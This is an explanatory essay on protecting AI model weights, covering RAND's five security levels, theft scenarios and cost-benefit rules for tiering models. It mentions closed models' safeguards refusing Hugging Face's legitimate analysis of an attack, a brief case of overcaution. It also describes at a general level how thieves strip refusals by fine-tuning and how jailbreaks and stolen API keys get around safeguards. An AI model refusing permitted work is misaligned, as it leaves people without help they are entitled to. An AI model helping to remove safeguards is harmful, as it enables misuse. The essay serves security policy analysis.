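# Protection Tiers for AI Model Weights and How Models Are Sorted into Them

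## What model weights are and what theft makes possible

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training. The weights and the model's architecture, which is the plan for combining those numbers, are enough to run the model, so whoever copies the weights has very nearly copied the model. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models secret, partly to protect an expensive product and, more recently, because some models may be able to help with a biological weapon or a large cyberattack. A thief would get that help without the limits the company places on its customers. But heavy security costs money and slows work down, and most models couldn't help anyone do great harm. One response is to sort models into protection tiers. Developers must guard all the models in a tier against theft to the same standard.

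### Weights, architecture, training and inference

A language model is a long series of arithmetic steps. It takes in text as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the list by a large table of learned numbers called weights, adds more learned numbers called biases, applies a simple fixed function, and passes the result to the next layer. A basic step is y = f(Wx + b), where x is the incoming list, W the table of weights and b the biases. In discussions of security, "the weights" means both W and b. The architecture specifies the number of layers, how they connect, the size of each table and the function f, but not the values in W and b.

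Training sets the weights. Developers usually start with random values, run the model on an enormous number of examples, and after each batch adjust the weights slightly to reduce the model's error. Inference is the use of the finished model. The weights stay fixed, and the computer uses them to calculate an answer to a user's prompt.

A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. In its study of how to secure model weights, the American research organisation RAND (2024) cites an estimate in the terabytes for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Two terabytes fit on one ordinary hard drive. Sending them out of a building over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about four and a half hours, which gives a watchful security team some chance of noticing.

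The weights of a closed-weight model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stay with the developer and the hosts it chooses. Users send prompts through a website or an API (an interface that lets other software make requests) and get back only the answers. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists Airbnb and DoorDash among the American companies that have deployed Chinese open-weight models. The NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, describes options in between, in which developers could give weights to vetted researchers but not to the public, or release a model in stages so that problems have time to surface.

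### What a thief can do that a customer can't

People also misuse closed models without stealing them. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that someone had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that the company could discover this because Claude runs on a system it oversees. Anthropic banned the accounts, reported them, and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards.

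Deployment safeguards are the limits a developer puts on what users can do with a hosted model. Some are in the weights, because the developer has trained the model to refuse certain requests. The rest are outside the model, such as filters that check prompts and answers, monitoring for suspicious patterns, and staff who close accounts. Someone who steals the weights gets everything the model learned, including the refusals, but not the filters, monitoring or staff.

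A thief can train away a model's refusals. Fine-tuning, which changes a finished model with a modest amount of further training, takes much less skill, money and computing power than building one. The NTIA notes that adversaries can use it to strip the safeguards from open models and then distribute the altered versions. The evidence comes from open-weight models because outsiders can legally work on them, but a stolen closed model would be equally vulnerable once it was running on the thief's machines. Models altered to stop refusing are called "abliterated". Peter Garraghan, the founder of the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has an abliterated version, and the model-sharing site Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 entries under the term. Neither figure is a reliable count, since Garraghan sells protection against such tampering and many of the entries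 are presumably variants of the same few models. Still, both suggest that trained refusals would not delay a determined thief for long.

Users can "jailbreak" hosted models with prompts that get around their refusals, and some developers let customers fine-tune closed models through an API, which the NTIA lists as another way around the safeguards. If a bad actor can get the same forbidden answer from a hosted model, theft adds less than it seems to as far as refusals go. But a thief has to remove the refusals only once and can then use the model unmonitored, whereas a jailbreaker has to keep getting past the defences and leaves a trail with a company that can fix the hole and close the account.

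Criminals can steal access to a model without stealing its weights. In a scheme that security researchers call LLMjacking, they take a company's login keys for a hosted model and resell the access. According to Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, Google's investigators saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and the total at some organisations reached $1 million before anyone revoked the access. Revoking a key ends the losses because it works only as long as the provider accepts it. Stolen weights work without a key, and the developer can't revoke them or send a correction to copies it doesn't control.

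The same independence also has legitimate uses. After intruders broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company wanted an AI model to help analyse the attack, but the safeguards on leading closed models blocked the work because it looked like an attempted exploit. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that its staff instead ran an open-weight model, GLM 5.2, on the company's own infrastructure and kept all of the attacker's data there. No outside company could see or refuse the request, and the same would be true for a thief running stolen weights.

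The one real limit on what a thief can do with stolen weights is hardware. A model that takes up terabytes needs a rack of specialised chips to run at a useful speed, and a thief who doesn't own one has to rent it. The NTIA makes a related point about open models, that large or heavily used ones are more likely to depend on commercial data centres, which affects how well takedown requests work. A provider that knew a small criminal group was running a stolen frontier model on its machines could cut off the group's access, but a government or large company with its own data centre wouldn't face that risk.

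### Why RAND starts with the weights

An AI company's code, training data, architecture and research techniques are worth stealing, as well as its model weights. RAND put the weights first because of both the risk and what is feasible to defend.

Theft of a model's weights is a risk because they hold the results of all the work that went into training it. To reproduce GPT-4 from scratch, a rival would need thousands of GPU-years of computing (one GPU-year is a single AI chip running for a year), a huge body of text and many research improvements. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the finished weights can skip all of this. According to RAND, the thief would then need only enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which they may be able to infer from the structure of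 the weights.

RAND estimates that inference, or running a trained model, costs less than $0.005 per thousand tokens. Tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, and a thousand of them make about 750 words. (RAND also gives a price of $0.0065 "per word", which must mean per thousand words.) At $0.005 per thousand tokens, $10,000 buys two billion tokens, or about 1.5 billion words. A thief would probably pay more, since the low figure depends on keeping expensive chips busy all day, and prices have changed since 2024. But the bill for two billion tokens would have to be thousands of times higher to approach the cost of training.

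Weights are easier to protect than a model's architecture or training data. An architecture is simple enough for an engineer to memorize, and many engineers need to know it to do their jobs. Training data often comes from public websites or commercial suppliers, so the developer never had sole control of it. Weights are large files, and although a company uses them constantly, hardly anyone needs to read them in full. The company can therefore put them behind an interface that lets staff and customers run the model without being able to copy it. The main difficulty is that a commercial model has to be available to customers at all hours, so the company can't keep the weights offline.

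Losing a company's other secrets can still do harm. A competitor with large data centres might learn more from research code, which would help with its next model, than from weights that will be out of date within a year. RAND acknowledges that code, data and architecture play a crucial role in security, but leaves them out of its study. Its case for focusing on weights is strongest when the thief wants to use a dangerous model now and could never have built one.

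### Leaks and thefts so far

By 2024, RAND could cite at least one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. It cites press reports about LLaMA, a Meta language model that leaked online in March 2023, and a model from the French company Mistral AI, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. RAND doesn't say which case is only arguable, but it is probably Mistral's, since the headline it cites puts "leak" in quotation marks and describes the model as "nearing" GPT-4's performance. The month before, Mistral had deliberately and permanently released a different model, Mixtral 8x7B, over a file-sharing network that no single party can shut down.

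Anyone can now legally download models much stronger than those in either case. As of November 2026, no developer of frontier models, meaning models that match the best of their day, appears to have publicly confirmed a theft of its weights.

The closest case is a breach at Fireworks AI, a company that runs open models for more than 10,000 customers. Fireworks found on October 6, 2026 that someone was misusing its internal credentials, and at first said it had no evidence of access to customers' models. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that the company's November 9 update said the attacker had reached login secrets, datasets and "incomplete model weights" for a limited set of accounts. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports the same admission in slightly different words. Neither account identifies the models or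 explains what was missing from the weights. Given the company's business, they may well have been customised versions of models that anyone can download. Fireworks blames a financially motivated group that resells access to language models, so the weights may not have been the attackers' target.

The case is more useful as a warning that a developer might lose a model without knowing it, or know and have good commercial reasons not to say so. Fireworks, with help from outside investigators, took a month to go from "no evidence" of theft to finding that partial weights had been taken. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' select committee on China, evidently isn't satisfied with what the companies have volunteered. *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters story by Alper in French translation, reports that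 Khanna wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI in the autumn of 2026 to ask for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to get at their weights. Alper writes that few cases of stolen weights are publicly known.

OpenAI and Anthropic have reported figures on a practice that readers can easily confuse with weight theft. They accuse Chinese companies, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of training their own models on the answers of American ones. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) goes further and attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted in this way. Whoever does this has to collect the answers through the hosted service, where the developer can spot and block the traffic, and then pay to train a new model that imitates the original. Better security for the weights would not stop this, because it doesn't involve taking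 them.

### Tiers and thresholds

A protection tier needs a security standard and a rule for deciding which models belong in it. The standard might be one of RAND's five security levels, which grade a system by the strongest kind of attacker it is likely to stop. The rule is often a capability threshold, which triggers stronger safeguards once a model has a stated ability, such as giving significant help to someone making a biological weapon. Anthropic published a policy along these lines in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. Both policies match a model's capabilities and risks to safety requirements that the company commits to meet. Under such a policy, a developer could leave a speech-transcription model on ordinary company servers but let only a few closely watched machines read the weights of a model that had crossed the biological weapons threshold.

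Should a developer protect some model weights more strongly than others, when it could guard them all to the highest standard it can afford? If so, what should determine a model's tier: its measured abilities, the computing power used to train it, a legal designation, or something else?

RAND's study excluded models whose weights are not critical to secure, including every model the public can already download. For the rest, RAND expected that security measures might come to vary with each model's assessed risk, though it described the assessment of large-scale risk as a young field.

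## The five security levels and what each one costs

RAND's 2024 report defines the five security levels, SL1 to SL5, that are commonly used to measure protection. Each level has a benchmark, a list of measures that RAND's experts thought would be roughly enough to stop the attackers at that level. The benchmarks are cumulative, so a company at SL4 has also done everything in SL1 to SL3.

### How RAND built the scale

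RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and 12 security specialists from government and industry. With their help, RAND divided attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time and money behind a single operation.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | People and time | Budget | Independent security layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
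| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | None specified |
| SL2 | OC2: professional opportunists | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | None specified |
| SL3 | OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, or an insider with fewer resources but real access | Up to $1 million | Two |
| SL4 | OC4: standard operations of leading state agencies | 100 specialists, one year | Up to $10 million | Four |
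| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion | Eight |

The classes describe operations, not the organisations that carry them out. The top cyber powers can mount OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, but only a handful of operations ever reach OC5. The budgets exclude infrastructure that states have already built and can reuse.

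"Securing AI Model Weights" lists 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories. Four cover conventional hacking: running unauthorised code, stealing credentials, breaking access controls, and bypassing them through a misconfigured system or a less secure copy. The other five are attacks specific to AI systems, eavesdropping and other indirect access to data, physical intrusion, tampering with suppliers, and recruiting or coercing people. Each vector on the list either has a known real case, has non-public cases that several experts vouched for, or is a newer technique that most of the experts who commented thought likely.

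The experts helped to score each vector from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. A score of 1 means that a single operation has at most a 20 percent chance of success, 2 means 20 to 40 percent, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80 percent. An operation succeeds if it gets the attacker closer to the weights, even if it doesn't reach them. The hypothetical victim is an average technology company with only SL1 protection. If the attack targets a specific defence, the victim also has that defence.

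RAND used the scores to place each defence in the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on the vector it blocks. Bribery, for example, scores 1 for OC1 and OC2 but 4 for OC3, so programmes to catch disloyal employees start at SL3. Getting a trained agent hired by the company scores 1 for OC1 to OC3 and 3 for OC4, so defences against it start at SL4.

Planting an agent is one of eight attack vectors that are probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. (The number is "about a dozen" in the report's summary.) The eight also include deliberate backdoors in security products and the use of leverage over the company, which is presumably why the advice to vet investors first appears at SL4. A developer that only has to stop criminals can leave out the defences against these eight vectors.

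The rule leaves some real risk. An attack with a 15 percent chance of success scores 1, so the benchmark for that class of attacker may contain no defence against it. If ten groups tried it independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80 percent. The scores are also rough. RAND calls them a "center of mass" of opinion rather than a mathematical average, and most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. The experts agreed much less about OC4 and OC5 than about weaker attackers. RAND therefore treated the rule as a starting point and revised the benchmarks with the experts in further rounds.

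### SL1 and SL2: ordinary good practice

SL1 should stop amateurs and more skilled hackers who attack at random. A company can meet much of this standard by using a modern cloud provider. The company encrypts the weights, limits access to relevant groups of employees, logs who used the weights and when, and installs software updates within about two weeks. The cost is small, and one person can be the whole security team. RAND advises companies at this level to buy standard security products, because products built in-house are more likely to introduce vulnerabilities than to fix them.

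SL2 should stop most professional hackers who are looking for an easy target. The company keeps the weights only on servers. Anyone who works with them directly must use a physical security key and authenticate again after a short gap, such as 60 seconds. Every interaction goes into a log that nobody can edit. Accredited outsiders test the defences, and qualified staff are on call day and night.

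SL2 costs more than SL1 but doesn't much change how researchers work. The whole development team can have access, and a researcher can copy the weights to another server if the copy gets the same protection. RAND excludes insiders from the SL2 threat model even though it calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

### SL3: almost nobody can read the weights

SL3 should stop organised crime groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. RAND groups them because defending against each takes a similar investment, although the measures only partly overlap. An employee who can read the weights can copy them, so at SL3 the company lets almost nobody read them. Staff might use only functions that the security team has checked, such as one that takes in text and returns the model's answer. Alternatively, they might run any code on a machine that releases very little data,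 perhaps less than 1 percent of the weights' size per year in total. Or they might work freely in a closed room where the computers have no outside connection and nobody may carry electronics in or out.

The limit on released data is hard to set. RAND suggests that each approved researcher could get a quota of one gigabyte a month, with a cap of perhaps 50 accounts. For a one-terabyte model, one researcher's quota comes to 1.2 percent of the model a year, and 50 accounts together could release a full model's worth of data in 20 months. Since a compressed or partial copy might still work well, RAND also advises companies to assume that the weights are effectively at least ten times smaller than the file, which reduces the 20 months to two. The quota would hinder one dishonest employee, but it gives much weaker protection against an intruder who controls many accounts.

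At SL3, RAND also caps the number of people with each kind of access at 100 for output-limited work, 50 for the isolated network, and 20 for making copies. The experts disagreed sharply about such caps. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless access is limited to roughly the low tens of people. Others thought a cut that large was unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. The report's partial answer is to give people more restricted interfaces.

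SL3 makes work much less convenient. Popular software for debugging and for interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model) needs full access to the weights, so teams would have to adapt it, move it to the isolated network or stop using it. Sensitive actions require a security review first, and employees with access go through extensive screening every six months. The security team needs at least two dozen people or 5 percent of the company's headcount, whichever is larger, so a developer with 4,000 employees would need 200. RAND doesn't express this requirement in dollars, but if each person cost the company $400,000 a year, the team would cost $80 million a year.

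SL3 is also the first level to require independent security layers. A layer counts only if experts believe it would still protect the weights after every other layer had failed completely. Testers attack each layer separately, and the failure of any layer counts as a failure of the whole system. The required number rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5 because stronger attackers have more "zero-days", which are flaws that a software maker doesn't yet know about. If the layers were truly independent, an attacker with an even chance of breaking each one would get through two layers 25 percent of the time, four layers 6 percent and eight layers 0.4 percent. In practice, layers often share a chip, a supplier or an administrator with too many permissions, and the extra layers then add much less protection.

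RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published in August 2026, is much closer to a standard than the 2024 benchmarks, which are explicitly not one. It contains 262 controls adapted from NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security measures from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND rates as highly feasible, and the aim is still to stop organised criminals and insiders. Auditors can check a company against the list, and a company that already uses NIST's catalogue can see which controls it lacks.

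RAND designed the controls so that a company could introduce them in stages within six to twelve months, which is a target rather than a record of how long developers have taken. The target seems plausible for a company that already keeps its weights in a few places, but a company whose researchers depend on unrestricted access to the weights might well take longer.

### SL4: hardware limits and a security veto

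SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies. At this level, RAND advises against trusting software or general-purpose hardware at critical points. The company keeps the weights in protected setups that are physically separate from its other systems and connect to them only through simple, specialised hardware. It bans phones and laptops near these setups. When the technology is available, it also uses confidential computing, in which a chip decrypts the weights only inside a sealed area that the rest of the machine can't read. The experts overwhelmingly favoured confidential computing, but in mid-2024 the version for AI chips wasn't ready for production.

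Hardware would also cap all data leaving a protected setup over the network, including answers to customers. RAND's example cap is 5 percent of the size of the weights per year. For a two-terabyte model, that is 100 gigabytes a year, or about 530 words of plain text a second at six bytes a word. A million customers sharing that cap would each get about 46 words a day. Compression would fit more text under the cap, and a company could run many separate setups, but each setup would contain another copy of the weights to guard.

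Output limits caused "heated debate", according to RAND. Some experts thought them an extremely useful defence that needn't interfere with legitimate use, while others thought them ineffective and very damaging. The figures above support the critics' view for a big commercial service, but the case for limits is much stronger for a model that only a few researchers use. RAND says the threshold needs more research.

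Staffing also gets harder, because the security team must include at least ten people with first-hand experience of state-level attacks, which few people have. RAND sets the team's size at about 100, although SL3's 5 percent rule already requires a larger team at a company with more than 2,000 employees. The team can veto product and network decisions. Changes to the code that controls access to the weights must be delayed, for example by 24 hours, so that colleagues have time to notice a malicious one.

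A developer would probably also have to give up some of its usual suppliers. RAND suspects that standard cloud services couldn't meet the storage rules, though a more customised service might. Popular machine-learning software would probably fail the security review because it depends on so many outside components. Securing or replacing it would take a very large effort.

### SL5: years of preparation

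SL5 is meant to stop the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities, though RAND claims only that such a system could "plausibly" stop most of them. The company can keep the weights on a completely isolated network, from which no more than 50 gigabytes of data may leave each month, or seal them inside tamper-proof devices that run and fine-tune the model but can't output the weights. RAND knew of no such device, and in 2024 it judged SL5 impossible for the time being.

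Even authorised staff may not work with the system alone. Armed guards protect it, and inspectors check every device on the isolated network, perhaps weekly. If someone loses an encryption key, the data it protected cannot be recovered. During an outage, staff must follow the security rules even if bypassing them would restore service sooner.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) explains that some of this has to start years ahead. It is an early draft written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that includes security engineers from frontier AI companies. The task force wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to. That means constructing buildings to standards based on those for protecting American intelligence secrets, and getting chipmakers to add protections while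 they are still designing a chip. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for instance, depend on the host computer's main processor for some of their isolation, and commercial chip security generally doesn't cover physical attacks.

The draft would also require each group of machines with direct access to the weights to stay in a single facility, and large transfers between facilities to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. They ask for workarounds and for evidence on whether long-distance connections could be safe enough.

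Governments have long guarded secrets from other states, but their methods don't transfer easily to AI companies. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, Thiergart (2025) said that American security clearances take too long for the AI industry, which employs a very high proportion of foreign technical staff. She expected the usual government practice of preventing teams from knowing about each other's work to have "prohibitive productivity costs". Few engineers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert. She left open whether a company at SL5 could still run its models for users.

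The experts in RAND's study agreed less about what each level requires as the levels got higher. They largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and differed over details of SL3, which some wanted slightly stricter and some slightly looser. At SL4 and SL5 they disagreed about fundamentals. A few thought the SL3 benchmark was already enough against every attacker, in which case spending more money to reach a higher level would add no protection. Others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation, so a developer could meet every SL5 requirement and still lose its weights.

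They agreed more on which measures to include in a benchmark than on which matter most, so a company that can afford only half of SL4 gets little guidance on which half to choose. RAND also warns that extra strength against one kind of attack doesn't make up for a gap elsewhere. Excellent software security won't help much if an intruder can walk into the data centre. The usual advice is to finish one level before paying for the next, but a developer that needs to move up several levels in a few years may have to start early on the parts that take longest.

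### The levels developers have reached

Public knowledge of developers' actual levels comes mostly from informed guesses. In her May 2025 talk, Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, while a few might be starting on SL4 and some were much lower. She said that none of this was publicly stated. As co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, she deals with the companies directly, so her estimate deserves some weight, although her group also exists to promote stronger security. She mentioned in passing that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops, and a company that allowed this would fail SL2 regardless of its other security measures.

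*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay written after Anthropic's Mythos model appeared in 2026, rates the security of frontier companies as "broadly equivalent" to SL3. Compared with the 2025 estimate, that suggests progress of about one level in a year, but two people can easily grade the same company differently. RAND published an SL3 plan in August 2026, which suggests it thought at least some developers still had work to do to reach that level.

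Public commitments are poor evidence of a company's security, since it can promise a level without having reached it. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, first author of the 2024 report, considers even the promises weak. He notes that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. Nevo blames commercial incentives. A company that spends heavily on security puts itself at a disadvantage if its rivals don't, and some of the harm from a breach falls on other people. For example, if a foreign state plants a backdoor to use in a future war, the company's profits don't suffer in peacetime.

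Outsiders may find it harder to guess a developer's security level as its security improves. At SL4, RAND tells companies to treat important details of the system that guards the weights as sensitive, so outsiders would probably learn least about the best-protected developers. An independent auditor with access to those details could publish a developer's level without revealing them.

Even a reliable grade wouldn't show whether a developer had protected a model well enough. RAND writes that the levels "do not, in and of themselves, imply what security outcomes are required". RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which adapts the method to research techniques, likewise leaves companies to decide which secrets deserve protection. A developer could spend a great deal of money protecting a harmless speech-transcription model at SL5, which is meant to stop the world's best spies, without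 contradicting either report.

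## The case for protecting some weights more than others

Strong security takes money, research time and the work of the few engineers who know how to stop a serious attacker. Spending these resources on a model that couldn't do much harm leaves less for protecting more dangerous ones. The case for unequal protection is that a developer should raise a model's security level only when the harm this prevents outweighs the resources it takes.

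### When an upgrade is worth its cost

Stated as a rule, a developer should raise a model's level when

(p1 − p2) × H > C

Here p1 is the chance that someone steals the weights within a year at the current level, and p2 is that chance after the upgrade. C is the yearly cost of the upgrade, including lost research time. H is the harm a theft would do, in dollars, averaged over everything a thief might do. If a thief has a 5 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage and would otherwise cause none, H is $50 billion.

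In a hypothetical example, a security upgrade costs $200 million a year per model and cuts the yearly chance of theft from 10 percent to 2 percent. That reduction is worth the cost only if a theft would do more than $2.5 billion of harm. The developer has a translation model whose theft would do $1 billion of harm, mostly in lost sales, and a biology model whose theft would do $50 billion. The upgrade would prevent $80 million of expected harm a year for the translation model, which is less than it costs, and $4 billion for the biology model. The developer should therefore buy the upgrade for the biology model but not for the translation model.

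The answer changes if both models can run on the same cluster (a group of connected machines). Once the developer has secured a cluster for the biology model, adding the translation model might cost only $20 million a year. That is less than the $80 million of harm the extra protection prevents, so the translation model should move up too. At this lower cost, any model with H above $250 million should join the cluster. A model's tier therefore depends partly on which other models its developer has.

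The rule also covers open-weight models. Anyone can get these weights however well a company guards its own copy, so p1 and p2 are equal and no upgrade is worth paying for.

Even a worthwhile upgrade can leave a lot of risk. With a 2 percent chance of theft, the biology model still carries $1 billion a year of expected harm, and the rule doesn't determine whether that is acceptable. A developer could instead set a risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept, and buy whatever security keeps the model within it. With a tolerance of $100 million a year, the developer would have to cut the chance of theft to 0.2 percent at any price, or stop using the model.

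Developers haven't published numbers like these. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety policies of 12 AI companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They think a policy should pair each measurable level of risk with a measurable level of protection, and show that this protection keeps risk within a stated tolerance. All 12 companies scored below 25 percent on defining a tolerance, and many used words such as "severe" without giving a way to measure them. The scores cover only published commitments, so companies might have better private estimates.

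The result also depends on whose harm the developer counts. RAND distinguishes a company's commercial reasons for securing a model from the security and interests of the broader public. Suppose only $1 billion of the biology model's $50 billion in harm would fall on the developer. If the developer counted only its own losses, the upgrade would save it $80 million a year, so it wouldn't pay $200 million, even though society as a whole would come out $3.8 billion ahead.

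### The Gordon-Loeb model

This rule is a simplified version of a well-known model in the economics of security. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a company should spend to protect a set of information, such as a customer list. They start with the probability t of an attack, the probability v that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing more, and the loss λ from a breach. They write L for tλ, so the expected loss is vL. If the company spends z, an attack's chance of success falls to S(z, v), and the net benefit is

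[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

The earlier p1 corresponds to t × v in Gordon and Loeb's notation, p2 to t × S(z, v), H to λ and C to z. The main difference is that Gordon and Loeb let the company spend any amount, whereas a tiering scheme offers only a few fixed steps. They assume each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before, so the company should keep spending until one more dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss.

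Gordon and Loeb worked through two formulas for how security spending reduces risk. One is S = v/(αz + 1)^β, where v is the chance that an attack succeeds without added spending, S is the chance after spending z, and α and β measure how productive the spending is. With β = 1, α = 0.00001 and a potential loss L of $400,000, a company that would certainly lose its data in an attack (v = 1) should spend $100,000, or 25 percent of its expected loss. If v is 0.5, it should spend about $41,000, or 21 percent. For both formulas and all allowed values of α and β, the best amount is less than 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the expected loss.

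Under the other formula, S = v^(αz + 1), very vulnerable information is extremely expensive to protect. With the same α and L, the company should spend nothing if v is below about 0.1, because the information is already fairly safe, or above about 0.7, because the money would achieve too little. A developer that had already sent copies of a model to dozens of outside hosts might be above the upper threshold, and might do better to spend the money on protecting a different model.

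The 37 percent figure has become a rule of thumb for security budgets. According to Maryland Smith's *Smith Researchers Produce New Framework for Smarter Cybersecurity Budgeting* (2026), Gordon, Loeb and a colleague still recommend it as a general ceiling now that AI has made attacks more frequent and more damaging.

The 37 percent rule is a poor guide to model weights, though, partly because Gordon and Loeb assume there are no fixed costs, while a new security level is mostly a large purchase that a developer either makes or doesn't. Suppose H in the example were $3 billion. The expected loss would be $300 million a year, and 37 percent of that is about $110 million. The $200 million upgrade would cost 67 percent of the expected loss, but the developer should still buy it because it would prevent $240 million of expected harm.

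The bound can also fail when spending is gradual. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* uses the formula S = v(1 − z/b)^k, in which spending b removes the risk completely. When k is just above 2, the best amount to spend can approach 50 percent of the expected loss. Without a technical condition about smoothness, k can fall towards 1 and the best amount can approach 100 percent. With k near 1, each dollar works almost as well as the last until the risk is gone, so there is little reason to stop early. Willemson sees no reason to assume that Gordon and Loeb's formulas describe any real defence, and the same is true of his own.

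More importantly, Gordon and Loeb's bound doesn't apply to the models that most need protection, because they exclude catastrophic losses and the protection of national or public assets. They assume a risk-neutral company, which treats a 1 percent chance of losing $50 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $500 million. Most people would pay extra to avoid the gamble, and Gordon and Loeb accept that a risk-averse company should spend more than they calculate.

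Comparing cost with prevented harm is still useful for choosing between tiers. Gordon, Loeb and Zhou (2020), in *Integrating cost–benefit analysis into the NIST Cybersecurity Framework via the Gordon–Loeb Model*, applied this comparison to NIST's four tiers of risk management, which range from mostly reactive to continuously updated. They argue that not every organisation should aim for the top tier. A small company might never recover fixed costs such as the salary of a chief information security officer, while a large public company probably would. Similarly, a small AI developer with one modest model may have no reason to build the kind of facility a frontier developer needs.

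### Shared machines and weak neighbours

One objection to tiers is that they're pointless when a developer's models share machines, software and staff, because securing one model secures them all. The shared cluster example partly supports this. Gordon and Loeb's model doesn't settle the question because it leaves out single investments that protect several sets of information.

Sharing a cluster can make the more dangerous model easier to steal. Moving a popular translation model into a biology model's cluster would bring in more customers, engineers and outside software. Suppose this raised the biology model's yearly chance of theft from 2 percent to 2.2 percent, adding $100 million a year in expected harm. If the move prevented $80 million of harm and cost $20 million, it would leave society $40 million worse off overall, so the developer should keep the models apart.

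Assigning tiers to clusters often makes more sense than assigning them to individual models. The developer still has to decide which models belong together, and an extra model may be worth including in a cluster only if few people need to use it.

Another risk with separate clusters is that an intruder might break into a weakly guarded one and use its passwords or network connections to reach a strongly guarded one. Attackers already do something similar between companies. *Analyzing Investment Incentives under METI's New Rating System* (Kanai and Matsuura, 2026) describes attacks on large companies and critical infrastructure that start at small suppliers with poor security.

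Suppose the translation cluster gave intruders a separate 3 percent chance a year of reaching the biology model. The total annual chance of theft would be about 4.9 percent instead of 2 percent, which adds almost $1.5 billion a year of expected harm. To prevent this, the developer could give the two clusters separate networks, passwords and administrators, and require at least basic security everywhere. C should include the cost of these measures. If a developer can't separate its clusters, the objection is right and the developer should guard them all to the same standard.

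### What labels tell a thief

A tier label might also help thieves by showing them which weights are worth stealing. Kanai and Matsuura assume, without testing it, that security labels deter attackers instead. They studied a scheme planned by Japan's economy ministry, METI, that will rate companies' security from three to five stars and list the companies in a public register. In their model, each higher rating deters more attackers before they try anything. This seems reasonable for criminals who would steal from any company and prefer an easy target, but a spy agency that wants a particular model can't switch to an easier target.

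Even so, a thief probably learns little from a label. Developers advertise their most capable models and publish their test results, so a competent thief already has a good idea of what to steal. A developer can also publish its rule for sorting models while keeping secret which machines hold the weights. Outsiders could then criticise the rule, though only an auditor with access could check that the developer followed it.

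Kanai and Matsuura's results suggest another problem with tiers. In their simulations, companies get a basic rating to avoid losing customers, but seek a higher one only if it brings in enough new business. Large subsidies for the lowest rating can leave companies stuck there, which they call the "checkbox compliance trap". AI developers may have even less commercial reason to move up. A supplier's poor security can give an attacker a route into its customers' systems, whereas the theft of a translation model's weights wouldn't usually hurt the model's users.

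### Commercial value as a reason to guard everything

A developer might reasonably want to protect all its weights because they're valuable, and this is a good argument for basic security on every closed-weight model. Whether it justifies a higher level depends on the same calculation, since H includes the company's own losses.

The $200 million upgrade would pay for itself only if a theft would cost the company at least $2.5 billion. Even if a theft wiped out the nearly $200 million that Google reportedly spent on training Gemini Ultra, the upgrade would save only about $16 million a year. But a model can be worth far more than it cost to train. If a company's best model earned tens of billions a year and a rival could use the weights to take some of its customers, a theft might well cost the company more than $2.5 billion. For a model like that, commercial value alone could justify strong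 protection.

The commercial argument for protecting weights is much weaker for older and more specialised models. A company's retired models may earn nothing, and a rival would gain little from a copy. Commercial value also leaves out most of the harm that theft could do to the public. A biology model that only 20 researchers use might earn almost no money but be the most dangerous model the company owns, and so need the highest level of protection.

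### The cost of sorting errors

Tiers save money only if developers can sort models accurately enough. Suppose again that every model needs its own $200 million upgrade. Upgrading a translation model would waste $120 million a year, because the upgrade costs $200 million and prevents $80 million of harm. Leaving a biology model at the lower level would cost society $3.8 billion a year. Missing one dangerous model is therefore about 32 times as expensive as overprotecting one fairly harmless model.

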